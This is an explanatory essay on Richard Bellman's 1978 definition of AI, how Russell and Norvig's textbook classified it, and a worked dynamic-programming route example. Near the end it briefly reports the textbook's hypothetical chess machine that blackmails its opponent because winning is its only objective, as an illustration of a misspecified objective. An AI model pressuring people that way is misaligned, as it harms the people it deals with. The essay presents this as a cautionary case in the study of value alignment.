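# Richard Bellman's 1978 Definition of Artificial Intelligence and Its Use in Russell and Norvig's Textbook

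## Bellman's 1978 book and what its definition says

Richard Bellman's definition of artificial intelligence (AI) comes from a short introductory book he published in 1978. He wrote of "activities that we associate with human thinking" and gave decision-making, problem solving and learning as examples. Most later readers know the definition from *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. They used it in a chart of definitions to illustrate "thinking humanly", their name for the approach of judging a program by how closely its reasoning matches human reasoning. Bellman's definition is human-referenced, meaning that it identifies AI by comparison with what people think or do. Bellman himself is best known for dynamic programming, a method for solving decision problems that run over many steps.

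Bellman (1920–1984) was an applied mathematician from New York who worked at Los Alamos during World War II and took his doctorate at Princeton. He then moved to the RAND Corporation, a research institute in Santa Monica, California, where he developed dynamic programming. INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, dates RAND's offer of a full-time post to 1952, while a tribute by R. E. Larson and L. A. Zadeh, which Golomb quotes in *Richard E. Bellman*, gives 1953 as the year he joined. In 1965 he left for the University of Southern California, where he was professor of mathematics, electrical engineering and medicine, and stayed until his death. Larson and Zadeh credit him with over six hundred papers and about forty books. INFORMS adds that he worried about how much computing dynamic programming needed, campaigned for the use of computers, and pursued AI "from a broad perspective".

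### The book

In *An Introduction to Artificial Intelligence* (1978), Bellman took up the question in its subtitle, *Can Computers Think?* Boyd & Fraser of San Francisco published the book, which has 146 pages, illustrations, bibliographies and an index. Some sources list the book under a different title. INFORMS puts the question before the introduction, and Open Library drops the words "An introduction to".

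The AI book was still unpublished when Bellman (1978) reviewed Eugene L. Lawler's *Combinatorial Optimization* for the May issue of the American Mathematical Society's *Bulletin*. In the review's reference list he gave the book's full title and publisher with the note "to appear", and listed it with his earlier works on sequential machines, graph algorithms and control processes. This shows little more than that he thought an introduction to AI worth citing to readers interested in combinatorial optimisation.

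The book's full text, its table of contents and contemporary reviews are not readily available online, so the definition's wording and page number come from people who quoted it later. None of them reported Bellman's answer to the question in his subtitle.

### The wording

Russell and Norvig's version of the definition begins "[The automation of] activities that we associate with human thinking". It then names decision-making, problem solving and learning as examples, and ends with an ellipsis. Square brackets conventionally mark words supplied by the person quoting, so "automation" is the textbook's word. It may summarise something Bellman wrote just before, or Russell and Norvig may have added it to turn a fragment into a definition. The ellipsis shows that they cut the quotation short.

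Dellermann, Ebel and colleagues (2019) quote the same words, without the bracketed opening, in *Hybrid Intelligence*, an article on combining human and machine abilities. They cite page 3 of Bellman's book, which suggests that they took the words from the book itself, since the textbook's chart gives no page number. But neither they nor Russell and Norvig quote the full sentence, and both stop after "learning". They also cite the textbook elsewhere in the same paragraph, so they may have taken the quotation from there.

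A closely related text, *Accelerating Entrepreneurial Decision-Making Through Hybrid Intelligence* (2021), gives the phrase as "activities that I associate with human thinking", again citing page 3. The "I" is almost certainly a slip. The surrounding passage follows Dellermann and colleagues nearly word for word, except that their "we mean" has become "I mean", so it looks as if someone changed the pronoun throughout, including in the quotation from Bellman. "We" is the better reading. With "I", the definition would report Bellman's own opinion instead of appealing to common opinion.

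The words placed before the phrase also affect what kind of thing AI is. If AI is "the automation of" certain activities, it is a project in which people hand those activities over to machines. Dellermann and colleagues instead write "systems that perform" the activities, which makes AI a class of machines. Bellman's quoted words fit either reading.

### What the phrase contains and what it leaves out

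Bellman's phrase refers to activities and gives three examples. The words "such as" leave the list open, so perception, conversation or telling jokes might also belong on it. The phrase gives only one criterion for deciding, which is whether the activity is linked to human thinking.

That link is loose. An activity qualifies because "we associate" it with thinking, and people could make that association even if the activity required no thought. The association can also change. Multiplying two eight-digit numbers looked like a feat of thinking when only people could do it, but it looks much less like one to anybody who grew up with a calculator. On a literal reading, then, multiplication could drop out of AI without any change in the machines that do it. The loose wording lets Bellman identify the subject without first defining thinking, but it offers no way to settle a disagreement between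 people whose associations differ.

Russell and Norvig's textbook adds automation as the aim, in brackets. The addition is reasonable because the subtitle of Bellman's book asks about computers, but any argument based on the word "automation" depends on Russell and Norvig's wording rather than Bellman's.

The phrase includes no test of success. A program that picks its chess moves at random is making decisions of a sort, and the phrase neither excludes it nor sets a standard of play it would have to meet. The phrase also doesn't require the machine to work as a mind does. A computer could reach its decision by a method no person has ever used and still be carrying out an activity that we associate with human thinking. This fits poorly with the heading that Russell and Norvig put over Bellman's words, and it is the main reason to keep the two separate.

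Bellman's definition doesn't require consciousness either. In *Why People Think Computers Can't*, Minsky (1982) wrote that most people believe computers will never really think, yet most also agree that computers do many things a person would have to think to do. They reconcile the two beliefs by calling the machine's performance a superficial imitation. Someone who holds that view can accept Bellman's phrase as a definition of AI and still answer no to the question in his subtitle.

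All of these are gaps in a fragment of one sentence. Bellman had 146 pages in which to fill them.

### Minsky's and McCarthy's definitions

According to *A brief history of AI* (2021), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, defined AI as the science of getting machines to do "things that would require intelligence if done by men". In his encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (1978), John McCarthy, who named the field, called it the branch of computer science "concerned with making machines behave intelligently". The article's surviving computer file dates from 9 May 1978, the same month as Bellman's review of Lawler.

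Minsky and Bellman both define AI by reference to people. Minsky's definition depends on whether a person would need intelligence to do the task. If someone shows that a person could do it by rote, the task no longer counts, whatever the public thinks. Bellman's definition depends on the public's view. McCarthy's opening definition doesn't mention people, but in the next sentence he writes that researchers hope eventually to build programs with "human-level or higher general intelligence". By the end of the article, the ultimate goal is to make computers more intelligent than people. Neither Minsky's nor Bellman's definition includes such a goal.

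McCarthy also says the field has a theoretical half, which tries to discover what intellectual mechanisms exist and how they work together to achieve goals. He puts the programs that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote to match human problem solving under "information processing psychology", which he treats as closely related to AI. Russell and Norvig call this work cognitive modelling, which means writing a program as a theory of how people think and testing it against data on people. Bellman's phrase would cover such a program only because it solves problems, and its likeness to a human mind would make no difference.

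McCarthy reports that a chess program by David Slate and Lawrence Atkins won the 1977 Minnesota Open with a master-level performance. The program counts as artificial intelligence under all three definitions. It examined hundreds of thousands of positions to win, and McCarthy concludes from this that many of the human ways of limiting search "remain to be understood". Nothing in Minsky's or Bellman's wording would prompt that remark, since neither definition covers how a machine does its task.

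McCarthy counts a program that finds a dog in a photograph as AI, and describes how it might match stored shapes against a partly hidden animal. Bellman's wording makes the program's status doubtful, because few people would describe noticing a dog as thinking. Minsky's wording is not much clearer, since small children manage the task easily and it is debatable whether it takes intelligence. A pocket calculator raises the opposite problem. Long division takes some intelligence when a person does it, so Minsky's definition seems to include the calculator. Whether Bellman's definition includes it depends on the decade. Under McCarthy's definition, it depends on the meaning of "intelligently", which he never defines.

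### Decision-making and learning in Bellman's earlier work

By 1978, Bellman had been writing about decision-making and learning, two of the activities he listed, as mathematical problems for more than twenty years. In *Dynamic Programming*, a short notice of the method, Bellman (1956) held that the more quantitative a field is, the better its claim to be a science, and that whatever remains qualitative in it is art. He considered decision-making "essentially an art" and expected it to remain so for some time, though quantitative elements were beginning to enter.

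Bellman and Kalaba (1959), in *Dynamic Programming and Adaptive Processes*, treat decision-making quantitatively. A system is in some state, and the decision-maker picks one of the available options. The state and the choice together determine the next state, or the probability of each possible next state. This repeats over a number of stages. A policy is a set of such choices, and an optimal policy maximises a score fixed in advance, which Bellman elsewhere called the criterion function. Decision-making in this sense doesn't require a mind, so the chooser could be an electronic controller as well as a general or a firm.

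Learning enters when the decision-maker doesn't know the odds. Bellman and Kalaba's example is a controller that tries to hold a number $u$ close to zero while chance keeps disturbing it:

$$u_{n+1} = a u_n + r_n + v_n$$

Here $a$ is a fixed constant, $v_n$ is the controller's push at stage $n$, which has a limited size, and $r_n$ is the disturbance, equal to 1 with probability $p$ and to 0 otherwise. If the controller knows $p$, this is an ordinary problem of control under uncertainty. If it doesn't, it starts with a prior distribution $dG(p)$, a weighting of the possible values of $p$. After it has seen $m$ ones and $n$ zeros it replaces that weighting by

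$$dG_{m,n}(p) = \frac{p^m(1-p)^n\,dG(p)}{\int_0^1 p^m(1-p)^n\,dG(p)}$$

This is Bayes' rule. Suppose the controller starts with all values of $p$ equally likely and then observes three ones and one zero. Its average estimate of $p$ moves from 1/2 to 2/3, and it now pushes harder against the disturbance. For a given prior, the two counts $m$ and $n$ contain everything it has learned. Bellman and Kalaba could therefore add the counts to the state and treat learning as part of a decision problem. They put the word "learning" in quotation marks, and they thought such theories essential for building machines that learn.

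*Dynamic Programming, Learning, and Adaptive Processes*, a RAND memorandum from a few years later, takes the idea further. Its digitised text carries no author's name, but the method is Bellman's and he wrote or co-wrote seven of the nine works it cites, the latest from August 1963. It describes levels of learning, the lowest of which is the ability to estimate unknown quantities efficiently until they become known. Above that is the ability to notice that one's model of the uncertainty is too simple and to bring in a better one. The author acknowledged that this was far from explaining people, and had "no idea" how the human mind takes in masses of data, conflicting information and imprecise criteria "and then makes a decision".

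Less is documented about problem solving, the remaining item on Bellman's list. In June 1962 he wrote a RAND memorandum titled *Dynamic programming, intelligent machines, and self-organizing systems*, which RAND's listing describes in one line as a discussion of some aspects of formulating and solving problems.

Bellman had little enthusiasm for AI as other people practised it. In *Bigger Computers and Better Mathematicians* (1964), he wanted the government to pay for research into far faster machines with far more memory, and complained that the leading people in computing were "overimpressed by the glamour" of intelligent machines and knew little of what mathematics and science needed. Four months later, in *Magic, Mathematics and Mystery* (1964), a talk to a meeting of control engineers, he counted "the explanation of intelligence and creativity" among the problems of control theory, but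 conceded that it was much less precise than the others.

Bellman made his fullest statement about minds in a symposium paper, *Hierarchies of Control Processes and the Evolution of Consciousness*, written no earlier than 1970. He identified instinct with a policy, and levels of consciousness with a hierarchy of control systems, each supervising the one below. He equated learning with adaptive control, the kind of process in the example above. He saw two limits to this approach. First, many of the most important control processes have no criterion function, or have too many, so there is no agreed score to maximise. Second, animals probably don't learn by dynamic programming. Bellman suspected that recognising patterns, translating and communicating depend on mechanisms that evolved in the brain over hundreds of millions of years, and that this was why mathematicians had made so little progress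 on these tasks.

Bellman used some of the same words in these papers and in the 1978 phrase, but that doesn't establish that he meant "decision-making" and "learning" in their technical senses when he wrote an introduction for beginners. If he did, a machine could do both without resembling a person in any way. In these earlier papers, he came closest to answering whether computers can think when he wrote that existing mathematical methods and computers "cannot yet compete" with the brain's inherited mechanisms.

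## How the textbook classified the definition, and when it dropped the quotation

Russell and Norvig quoted Bellman's phrase without any of this mathematical background. The chart containing the quotation appeared in the opening chapter of their textbook's first three editions, published between 1995 and 2010. The fourth edition, published in 2020, omits both the chart and the quotation.

### The chart of definitions

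The chart in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the third edition (2010), contains eight quotations. Russell and Norvig quote Bellman, the philosopher John Haugeland, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and five AI textbooks. The textbooks are by Eugene Charniak and Drew McDermott; Patrick Winston; Elaine Rich and Kevin Knight; David Poole and colleagues; and Nils Nilsson.

The definitions in the chart's top row are about thought processes and reasoning, and those in the bottom row are about behaviour. Success means fidelity to human performance in the left column and meeting an ideal standard, rationality, in the right column. Russell and Norvig explain rationality as doing the right thing given the information available. The table below paraphrases the quotations.

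| | Human performance | Rationality |
|---|---|---|
| Thought | Thinking humanly. Haugeland (1985): making computers think, with real minds. Bellman (1978): automating activities that people link with human thinking. | Thinking rationally. Charniak and McDermott (1985): studying mental faculties with computational models. Winston (1992): studying the computations behind perceiving, reasoning and acting. |
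| Behaviour | Acting humanly. Kurzweil (1990): building machines for jobs that take intelligence when people do them. Rich and Knight (1991): getting computers to do what people currently do better. | Acting rationally. Poole and colleagues (1998): studying how to design intelligent agents. Nilsson (1998): intelligent behaviour in artefacts. |

The sorting is rough. None of the four quotations in the right column mentions rationality or any other ideal, and they seem to be there because they don't mention people. But Haugeland's quotation, which is grouped with Bellman's, doesn't mention people either, only machines with minds, so Bellman's is the only one in that group that contains the word "human". Winston's definition is in the row for thought but includes acting. Charniak and McDermott's would suit "thinking humanly" at least as well as Bellman's does, since cognitive modellers build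 computational models of mental faculties.

### What the four headings mean

Russell and Norvig explain acting humanly through the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. An interrogator poses written questions, and a computer passes if the interrogator can't tell whether the answers come from a person or a machine. To pass, it would have to handle natural language, store knowledge, reason and learn. A "total" Turing test adds a video signal and a hatch for passing objects, so the computer would also need vision and robotics. Russell and Norvig say that these six disciplines make up most of AI, but that researchers have spent little effort on passing the test. They compare this with flight, which engineers achieved after they stopped imitating birds.

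Thinking rationally is the "laws of thought" approach, which began with Aristotle's syllogisms and continued in formal logic. A program meets this standard if its conclusions follow from its premises. Russell and Norvig see two obstacles. Informal or uncertain knowledge is hard to write in logical notation, and a problem that a program can solve in principle may take too much computation in practice. Even a few hundred facts can exhaust the resources of any computer that has no guidance about which reasoning steps to try first.

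A rational agent acts to get the best outcome or, under uncertainty, the best expected outcome. It can do so without reasoning, as when someone jerks a hand away from a hot stove. Russell and Norvig adopt the rational-agent approach for the rest of the book.

Researchers can't show that a program is "thinking humanly" without knowing how humans think, which the third edition says they can learn through introspection, psychological experiments and brain imaging. Cognitive modellers write the resulting theory as a program. If the program's behaviour matches people's, that is evidence that some of its mechanisms could also operate in humans. The evidence is weak if researchers compare only the answers, because a calculator and a schoolchild can get the same answer to 7 × 8 by different methods.

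Russell and Norvig's example is the General Problem Solver, which Newell and Simon described in 1961. *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holme and Tsvetkova, 2025) reproduces part of the program's flow chart, which has three types of goal: transform one object into another, reduce a difference between two objects, and apply an operator to an object. To transform *a* into *b*, the program compares them, sets a goal of reducing the difference it finds, and looks for an operator that affects that difference. If *a* is not in a form that the operator accepts, the program first sets a goal of changing it into that form. A person goes through much the same steps when they want to hang a picture, need a hammer for the nail, and remember that the hammer is in the garage.

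Newell and Simon were more concerned with comparing the program's reasoning steps with those of human subjects working on the same problems than with whether it solved the problems correctly. A program could get every answer right and still be a bad theory of human thinking if it took steps that no subject took. Russell and Norvig say that early AI authors often argued that an algorithm must be a good model of people because it performed well, or the reverse. They think that both AI and cognitive science developed faster once researchers separated these claims.

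Newell and Simon, who developed the General Problem Solver, stated explicitly that Turing did not inspire their AI, according to Holme and Tsvetkova.

### Whether Bellman's phrase belongs under "thinking humanly"

At the end of the chapter *Introduction*, Russell and Norvig reduce the scheme to two questions: whether readers are concerned with thinking or behaviour, and whether they want to model humans or work from an ideal standard. For Bellman's definition, the answers are fairly clear. He lists activities that people associate with human thinking, and he mentions no ideal. Decision-making and learning are also largely hidden, unlike a conversation with Turing's interrogator. "Thinking humanly" is a reasonable choice for anyone who has only the quotation and must choose one of the four groups.

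The objection is that Bellman's phrase leaves the machine's method open. The same chapter describes "normative expert systems", which Judea Pearl, Eric Horvitz and David Heckerman promoted in the 1980s. Microsoft included several in Windows to diagnose and correct problems. That is problem solving, so the programs fit Bellman's phrase, but they don't fit the heading above it because their designers deliberately made them follow the laws of decision theory instead of imitating the thought steps of human experts.

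One of the chapter's exercises gives a similar result. In it, readers consider how far supermarket bar code scanners, web search engines, voice-activated telephone menus and internet routing algorithms are instances of AI. None of them is a theory of how people think, so cognitive modelling excludes all four. Bellman's phrase probably excludes the scanner too, but there is a good case that it includes the search engine. People associate picking out the few useful documents in an enormous collection with a librarian's thinking, even though no librarian could do it the way a search engine does.

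The phrase therefore seems to fit equally well with the definitions under acting humanly. Kurzweil refers to functions that require intelligence when people perform them, and like Bellman, he does not specify how a machine must perform them.

Rich and Knight's definition also resembles Bellman's in that activities can drop out of it. It covers things that people do better "at the moment", so a task stops being AI when machines overtake people at it. An activity drops out of Bellman's definition only when people stop associating it with thought, which may happen much later or never. Chess stopped meeting Rich and Knight's condition around 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, but most people would probably still say that chess involves thinking.

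Moving Bellman's phrase to "acting humanly" would not solve the problem. The Turing test requires a machine to pass for a person, so a machine that answered hard arithmetic questions instantly would fail, but it would still satisfy Kurzweil's definition. Kurzweil, Rich and Knight, and Bellman all use people to decide which tasks belong to AI, but none of them, at least in the words quoted, requires the machine to think or behave like a person. The chart has no group for such definitions.

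Russell and Norvig could reply that they were sorting quotations by subject and standard, not the research programmes of the people who wrote them. On this view, where they placed Bellman's words doesn't show how he would have built a machine, and his mathematical work on control doesn't count against the placement.

This reply is convincing for the rows of the chart, since Bellman's subject is thinking, but less convincing for the columns. Russell and Norvig define the left column by how its definitions measure success, and Bellman's phrase contains no measure of success. It is in that column because it mentions people and doesn't mention an ideal. The textbook also ties the heading to a research programme, in a section titled "Thinking humanly: The cognitive modeling approach". Readers who go from the chart to that section could easily take Bellman for a cognitive modeller, though his earlier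 papers on decisions and learning suggest he wasn't one.

### The scheme in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*

The entry *Artificial Intelligence* in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* adopts the four-part scheme and says that it has "considerable currency" in the field. It treats each of the four groups as a possible goal that completes the sentence "AI is the field that aims at building ...". For systems that think like humans, it quotes Haugeland but not Bellman. Haugeland's definition fits this format better because it names something to build, a machine with a mind, whereas Bellman's lists activities. The entry adds that most popular stories about AI belong in this group, and gives the television series *Westworld* as an example.

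According to the entry, the four groups plausibly cover every definition, though this may not be entirely uncontroversial. Bellman's phrase is not a counterexample, because it fits more than one group. The entry's warning about the line between thinking and acting is more relevant. Planning researchers often study reasoning in isolation but hope that others will embed their results in systems that carry out the plans, so their work belongs on both sides of the line. Decision-making, the first activity on Bellman's list, also belongs on both sides, because a decision involves thinking and normally ends in an action.

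How a book is classified can depend on which sentence is quoted. From Nilsson's 1998 textbook, Russell and Norvig chose a line about intelligent behaviour in artefacts and put it under acting rationally. The encyclopedia entry attributes to the same book the view that AI is the field devoted to building an artefact that can pass the Turing test, which would make it a clear case of acting humanly. Russell and Norvig put their quotation from Charniak and McDermott's book under thinking rationally, but the entry also quotes Charniak and McDermott as saying that AI's ultimate goal is "to build a person, or, more humbly, an animal". If one sentence can misrepresent a whole textbook, the fragment from Bellman is poor evidence about his book as a whole.

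The entry also describes a simpler definition, proposed by Newell in 1973, in which AI is the field devoted to building artefacts that are intelligent as measured by intelligence tests and other tests of mental ability. Thomas Evans's 1968 program ANALOGY, for instance, solved the kind of geometric puzzles common in such tests. Like Bellman's definition, Newell's starts from abilities that people value in each other, but it uses test scores to measure them.

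The entry places Russell and Norvig "firmly" in the acting rationally camp and calls their textbook a book-length defence of that approach. Most readers of Bellman's phrase have therefore met it in a textbook that uses it to illustrate an approach other than the one Russell and Norvig preferred.

### The chart from 1995 to 2020

In the first edition (1995), the four groups were "Systems that think like humans", "Systems that act like humans", "Systems that think rationally" and "Systems that act rationally". Bellman's phrase was already beside Haugeland's, with the same words in brackets. The group for acting rationally contained quotations from Robert Schalkoff and from George Luger and William Stubblefield. In the second edition (2003), Russell and Norvig replaced both with the 1998 definitions by Poole and colleagues and by Nilsson. The definition by Poole and colleagues, which mentions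 "intelligent agents", was closer to the textbook's theme. Russell and Norvig did not change the other six quotations, including Bellman's.

In the second edition (2003), Russell and Norvig introduced the chart as definitions "according to eight textbooks" and wrote that, "roughly", the ones on top were about thought. By 2010 they had dropped "roughly" and called them only eight definitions, although the quotations were the same. They also shortened the group names, so that "Systems that think like humans" became "Thinking Humanly". The new name suits Bellman slightly better, since he wrote about activities, not systems. In the text on cognitive modelling, they added brain imaging to the second edition's two ways of studying human thought.

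*Uvod*, the opening chapter of a Serbian translation, follows the third edition's text, including the passage on brain imaging, but its chart still has the older heading "Sistemi koji misle kao ljudi" ("Systems that think like humans"). The translator may have reused a chart from the second edition or worked from an early version of the third. The chart includes Bellman's phrase with its brackets, and with "learning" translated as "obučavanje", a word closer to "training".

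Russell and Norvig removed the chart in the fourth edition. The section that had contained it, *What Is AI?*, keeps the four approaches and much of the text about them but quotes no definitions. It explains the two axes in prose and uses them to classify ideas of intelligence, whereas the chart classified definitions of AI. Bellman's phrase would have been awkward to include because it doesn't define intelligence. The General Problem Solver is still the example of thinking humanly, but Russell and Norvig now describe Newell and Simon as comparing the "sequence and timing" of its steps with those of their subjects. They also present the Turing test as a thought experiment for avoiding the vague question "Can a machine think?", which is nearly the subtitle of Bellman's book.

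Russell and Norvig gave no reason for the removal. Their preface to the fourth edition lists the main changes since 2010, such as more machine learning and a new account of the objectives people give to machines, but doesn't mention the chart. It says that about a quarter of the material is new and that they largely rewrote the rest, so they may have dropped the chart while rewriting. They removed all eight quotations together, and even the newest were 22 years old, so nothing suggests that they objected to Bellman's in particular. The bibliography serves all 28 chapters, so it may still list his 1978 book.

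## A route-finding problem judged by Bellman's definition and the textbook's four standards

An example makes it easier to see how poorly Bellman's phrase fits the heading "thinking humanly." Suppose a traveller wants the cheapest route from A to G on a map of five one-way roads. The road from A to B costs 1 and the road from A to C costs 4. From B, the road to C costs 2 and the road to G costs 7. From C, the road to G costs 3.

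### The cheapest route

Bellman took up this kind of problem in a RAND paper, *On a routing problem* (1956). His version has N cities with a road between every two, and the aim is to save time instead of money. The times aren't proportional to the distances, because the roads vary in quality and traffic. Let $t_{ij}$ be the cost of the road from place $i$ to place $j$, and let $f_i$ be the lowest possible cost of getting from $i$ to the goal. Then $f$ is 0 at the goal, and everywhere else

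$$f_i = \min_{j \neq i}\,(t_{ij} + f_j)$$

Each possible next place has a total cost, which is the cost of the road to it plus the lowest cost from there to the destination. The lowest cost from the current place is the smallest of these totals.

On the small map, the calculation runs backwards from G, where the remaining cost is 0. The only road onward from C goes to G, so the lowest cost from C is 3. From B, the cost is 7 by the direct road and 2 + 3 = 5 through C, so the lowest is 5. From A, the cost is 1 + 5 = 6 going to B first and 4 + 3 = 7 going to C first. The lowest cost from A is therefore 6, and the route is A, B, C, G.

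The method works because, from any point on a cheapest route, the rest of the route must also be a cheapest way to the destination. If there were a cheaper way from B to G, the traveller could switch to it and lower the total. Bellman called this the principle of optimality. Dreyfus (2002) collected passages from Bellman's autobiography in *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming*. In them, his colleague Oliver Gross objects that the principle is not rigorous. "Of course not," Bellman replied. "It's not even precise." He thought a good principle should guide the intuition.

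Many maps have loops, so that the best cost from B depends on the best cost from C and the other way round. There is then no obvious place to begin. Bellman's answer was to start with a rough set of costs and improve it by applying the equation repeatedly. One simple start is to allow only direct roads to the goal:

| Roads allowed | Best cost from A | From B | From C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | No route | 7 | 3 |
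| Up to two | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Up to three | 6 | 5 | 3 |

When no road has a negative cost, some cheapest route visits no place twice, so on a map of N places it uses at most N − 1 roads. The maximum number of rounds is therefore known in advance. The example has only three routes, costing 8, 7 and 6, which anyone could list. With twelve places and a road between every two, there are nearly ten million routes that don't repeat a place, but Bellman's method needs only about 1,200 additions.

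The calculation also produces a policy: from A go to B, from B go to C, and from C go to G. A traveller who ends up at C by mistake can continue from there without recalculating. Bellman recalled that it took him some time to see that a solution could be "a rule telling the decisionmaker what to do" instead of a set of numbers.

### Two programs and the four standards

A traveller might compare only the last stretch of each route. The road to G costs 7 from B and 3 from C, so this traveller goes through C, at a total cost of 7, and doesn't notice the road from B to C. One program, the optimiser, runs Bellman's recursion and returns the minimum cost, 6, and the route that achieves it. Another, the imitator, follows the traveller's steps and makes the same choice.

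Both programs fit Bellman's phrase, because choosing a route is decision-making and most people would associate it with thinking. The phrase sets no standard of success and requires no particular method, so it gives no reason to prefer either program.

The imitator does better by the standard of thinking humanly. The optimiser starts at the goal and works out the best route from every place, which the traveller never did. But matching one person on one map is weak evidence, since a program that replayed a recording of the traveller would match just as well. A cognitive modeller would want the imitator to predict what people do on new maps, including maps where the shorter last stretch starts from B.

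Acting humanly concerns only behaviour, and whether a program meets this standard depends on which people it has to match. The imitator takes the traveller's route and the optimiser doesn't. But many people would find the route costing 6 on such a small map, so an interrogator in a Turing test could not identify the optimiser from its answer. If it answered instantly for a map of twelve places, the interrogator could probably tell that it was a program.

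The optimiser also meets the standard of thinking rationally, because each cost it computes follows from the road costs and the costs it has already worked out. The imitator fails this standard if it reasons that C is closer to G than B is and so the route through C must be cheapest, but it meets the standard if it infers only that the route through C costs 7, even though that route is not the best available.

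Under the acting rationally standard, the optimiser does best if it actually takes the route, since printing the number 6 isn't enough to reach G. The imitator takes a route totalling 7 when one totalling 6 is available. That is a failure only if the map showed the road from B to C. Without that road, the two remaining routes would total 8 and 7, and the traveller's choice would be the rational one.

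The traveller may also have been content with any route that cost 7 or less. Herbert Simon called this satisficing, which means choosing an option that is good enough instead of calculating the best one. According to Russell and Norvig (2020), Simon won the 1978 Nobel Prize in economics for showing that models based on satisficing described people's actual behaviour better.

Thinking humanly and acting rationally can therefore require opposite changes to the same program. If a programmer corrected the imitator to find the route costing 6, it would become a better rational agent and a worse model of the traveller, but it would fit Bellman's phrase just as well as before.

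### Bellman's mathematics in the textbook

In the chart of definitions, Bellman's phrase illustrates thinking humanly. Elsewhere in the same chapter, in their history of economics, Russell and Norvig credit him with mathematics that they use for rational agents. They write that economists had mostly neglected decisions whose payoffs arrive only after several actions in sequence. Operations researchers took up the question, and Russell and Norvig say that Bellman's work of 1957 formalised a class of such problems, called Markov decision processes. They study these in chapter 17 and return to them in chapter 22, on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. *Foundations of Computational Agents*, another AI textbook, also traces Markov decision processes to Bellman in 1957.

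A Markov decision process is a problem of repeated choice. The decision-maker sees the current state and chooses an action, and together these determine the reward and the probability of each next state. Puterman and Chan (2021) list its components as decision epochs, states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. On the small map, the decision epochs are the moments when the traveller reaches a place and chooses a road. The places are the states, the roads are the actions, and the costs are negative rewards. Each transition has probability 1 because a road always leads where the map shows.

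Chance makes the problem harder. *CS 486/686 Lecture 21 Markov Decision Process*, a set of university lecture notes, uses a robot that sometimes moves at a right angle to the direction it intended. Something similar could happen at B. Suppose a traveller heading for C misses the turning with probability $p$ and has to take the road to G, at a cost of 7. The expected cost from B is then

$$5(1-p) + 7p = 5 + 2p$$

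and the expected cost from A through B is $6 + 2p$. The route through C still costs 7, so it becomes the better choice when $p$ is more than one half. The same recursion handles both versions, except that it now averages over the possible next places before taking the minimum. Bellman had in fact developed dynamic programming for problems involving chance, and he later reproached himself for taking several years to apply it to control problems without any.

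In the third edition, the chart is on page 2 and the credit for Markov decision processes is on page 10. Russell and Norvig do not connect the two passages. The connection may have been easy to miss partly because, according to their history, AI research developed separately from economics and operations research for many years, in part because rational decisions seemed so complex to compute. They date the revival of AI researchers' interest in decision theory to the 1990s, so in 1978 many people in AI might not have regarded Bellman's mathematics as part of their subject.

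Bellman seems to have seen a closer link. He recalled that when he needed a name for his work on multistage decisions in the autumn of 1950, he was "interested in planning, in decision making, in thinking". He wrote that he chose "dynamic programming" to hide the mathematics from Charles Wilson, a Secretary of Defense who hated the word "research". The story, which Dreyfus reprints from Bellman's 1984 autobiography, can't be accurate in every detail, because Wilson took office only in 1953. It is still reasonable evidence that Bellman, looking back, connected his mathematics with thinking, though not that he meant the 1978 phrase mathematically.

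Russell and Norvig give two reasons for preferring the rational-agent approach. First, it covers more cases than the "laws of thought" approach does, since an agent can act rationally by drawing correct inferences but also, in some situations, without drawing any. Second, rationality has a precise mathematical definition, so researchers can often derive a design that provably meets it. They largely can't do this if the goal is to imitate people.

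The route problem illustrates the second reason. Once the costs are fixed, anyone can prove that no route costs less than 6, and the recursion follows directly from the definition of a cheapest route. No comparable proof could establish that the imitator thinks like the traveller, because a new observation might always contradict that claim.

Russell and Norvig acknowledge that the mathematical standard is often impossible to meet in full. If the traveller also has twenty parcels to deliver along the way, the best next road depends on which parcels are left, and there are more than a million combinations of remaining parcels for each place on the map. Russell and Norvig still consider perfect rationality a good starting point for analysis, and they treat limited rationality, which means acting well without enough computing time, as a separate subject.

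The agent theme was prominent from the first edition, whose jacket advertised it as "the intelligent agent book". Nilsson (1996), whom Russell and Norvig later quoted in the chart, wrote a twelve-page review of that edition for the journal *Artificial Intelligence*.

### The standard model and an unstated cost

In the fourth edition, Russell and Norvig qualify their support for the approach. They use the name "standard model" for building machines that optimise an objective people supply, and they find the same pattern in control theory, where a controller minimises a cost function, and in operations research, where a policy maximises a sum of rewards. Bellman worked in both fields, and *Dynamic Programming and Feedback Control* (Bellman and Kalaba, 1959) treats feedback control as a multistage decision process.

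Russell and Norvig question the standard model's assumption that the objective is fully specified. They accept it for chess and for finding shortest paths, where the objective is part of the task, but it is much less reliable in ordinary life. A self-driving car with safety as its only goal would stay in the garage, so someone has to decide how much risk a journey is worth. Russell and Norvig use the term "value alignment problem" for the problem of making a machine's objective agree with people's true preferences.

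The route problem is no longer an artificial exercise if the road from B to C is dangerous and the costs leave out the danger. Suppose avoiding that danger is worth 5 to the traveller. The optimiser still returns A, B, C, G at a stated cost of 6, but the true cost to the traveller is 11. The route through C that avoids the dangerous road costs 7, so it is now better. It is the best route whenever avoiding the danger is worth more than 1.

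The recursion gives the correct answer for the costs it received, and more computing power wouldn't help. On a larger map, a more thorough search would be better at finding low-cost roads, including those whose costs are low only because the map omits their problems. Russell and Norvig make the general point that an incorrect objective has worse consequences the more intelligent the system is. Their example is a chess machine that can reason beyond the board and might blackmail its opponent, because winning is its only objective.

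Going through C seemed to be a mistake, but a traveller who knew the road from B was dangerous would have a good reason to choose the same route. From the choice alone, we can't tell an oversight from a preference that the costs leave out. The imitator would avoid the dangerous road in either case, but only because it copies the traveller.

Russell and Norvig propose machines that pursue people's objectives while remaining uncertain what those objectives are, which would give the machines an incentive to ask. Suppose the optimiser assigns a probability of 0.3 to the danger, which again adds 5 to the traveller's cost. The route through B then has an expected cost of 6 + 0.3 × 5 = 7.5, so without more information the program should go through C, at a cost of 7. If it can ask first, it will take the route costing 6 with probability 0.7 and the route costing 7 with probability 0.3, for an expected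 cost of 6.3. Asking is therefore worthwhile if it adds less than 0.7 to the cost. This assumes that the program has considered that the road might be dangerous, and that the answer it gets is honest and accurate.

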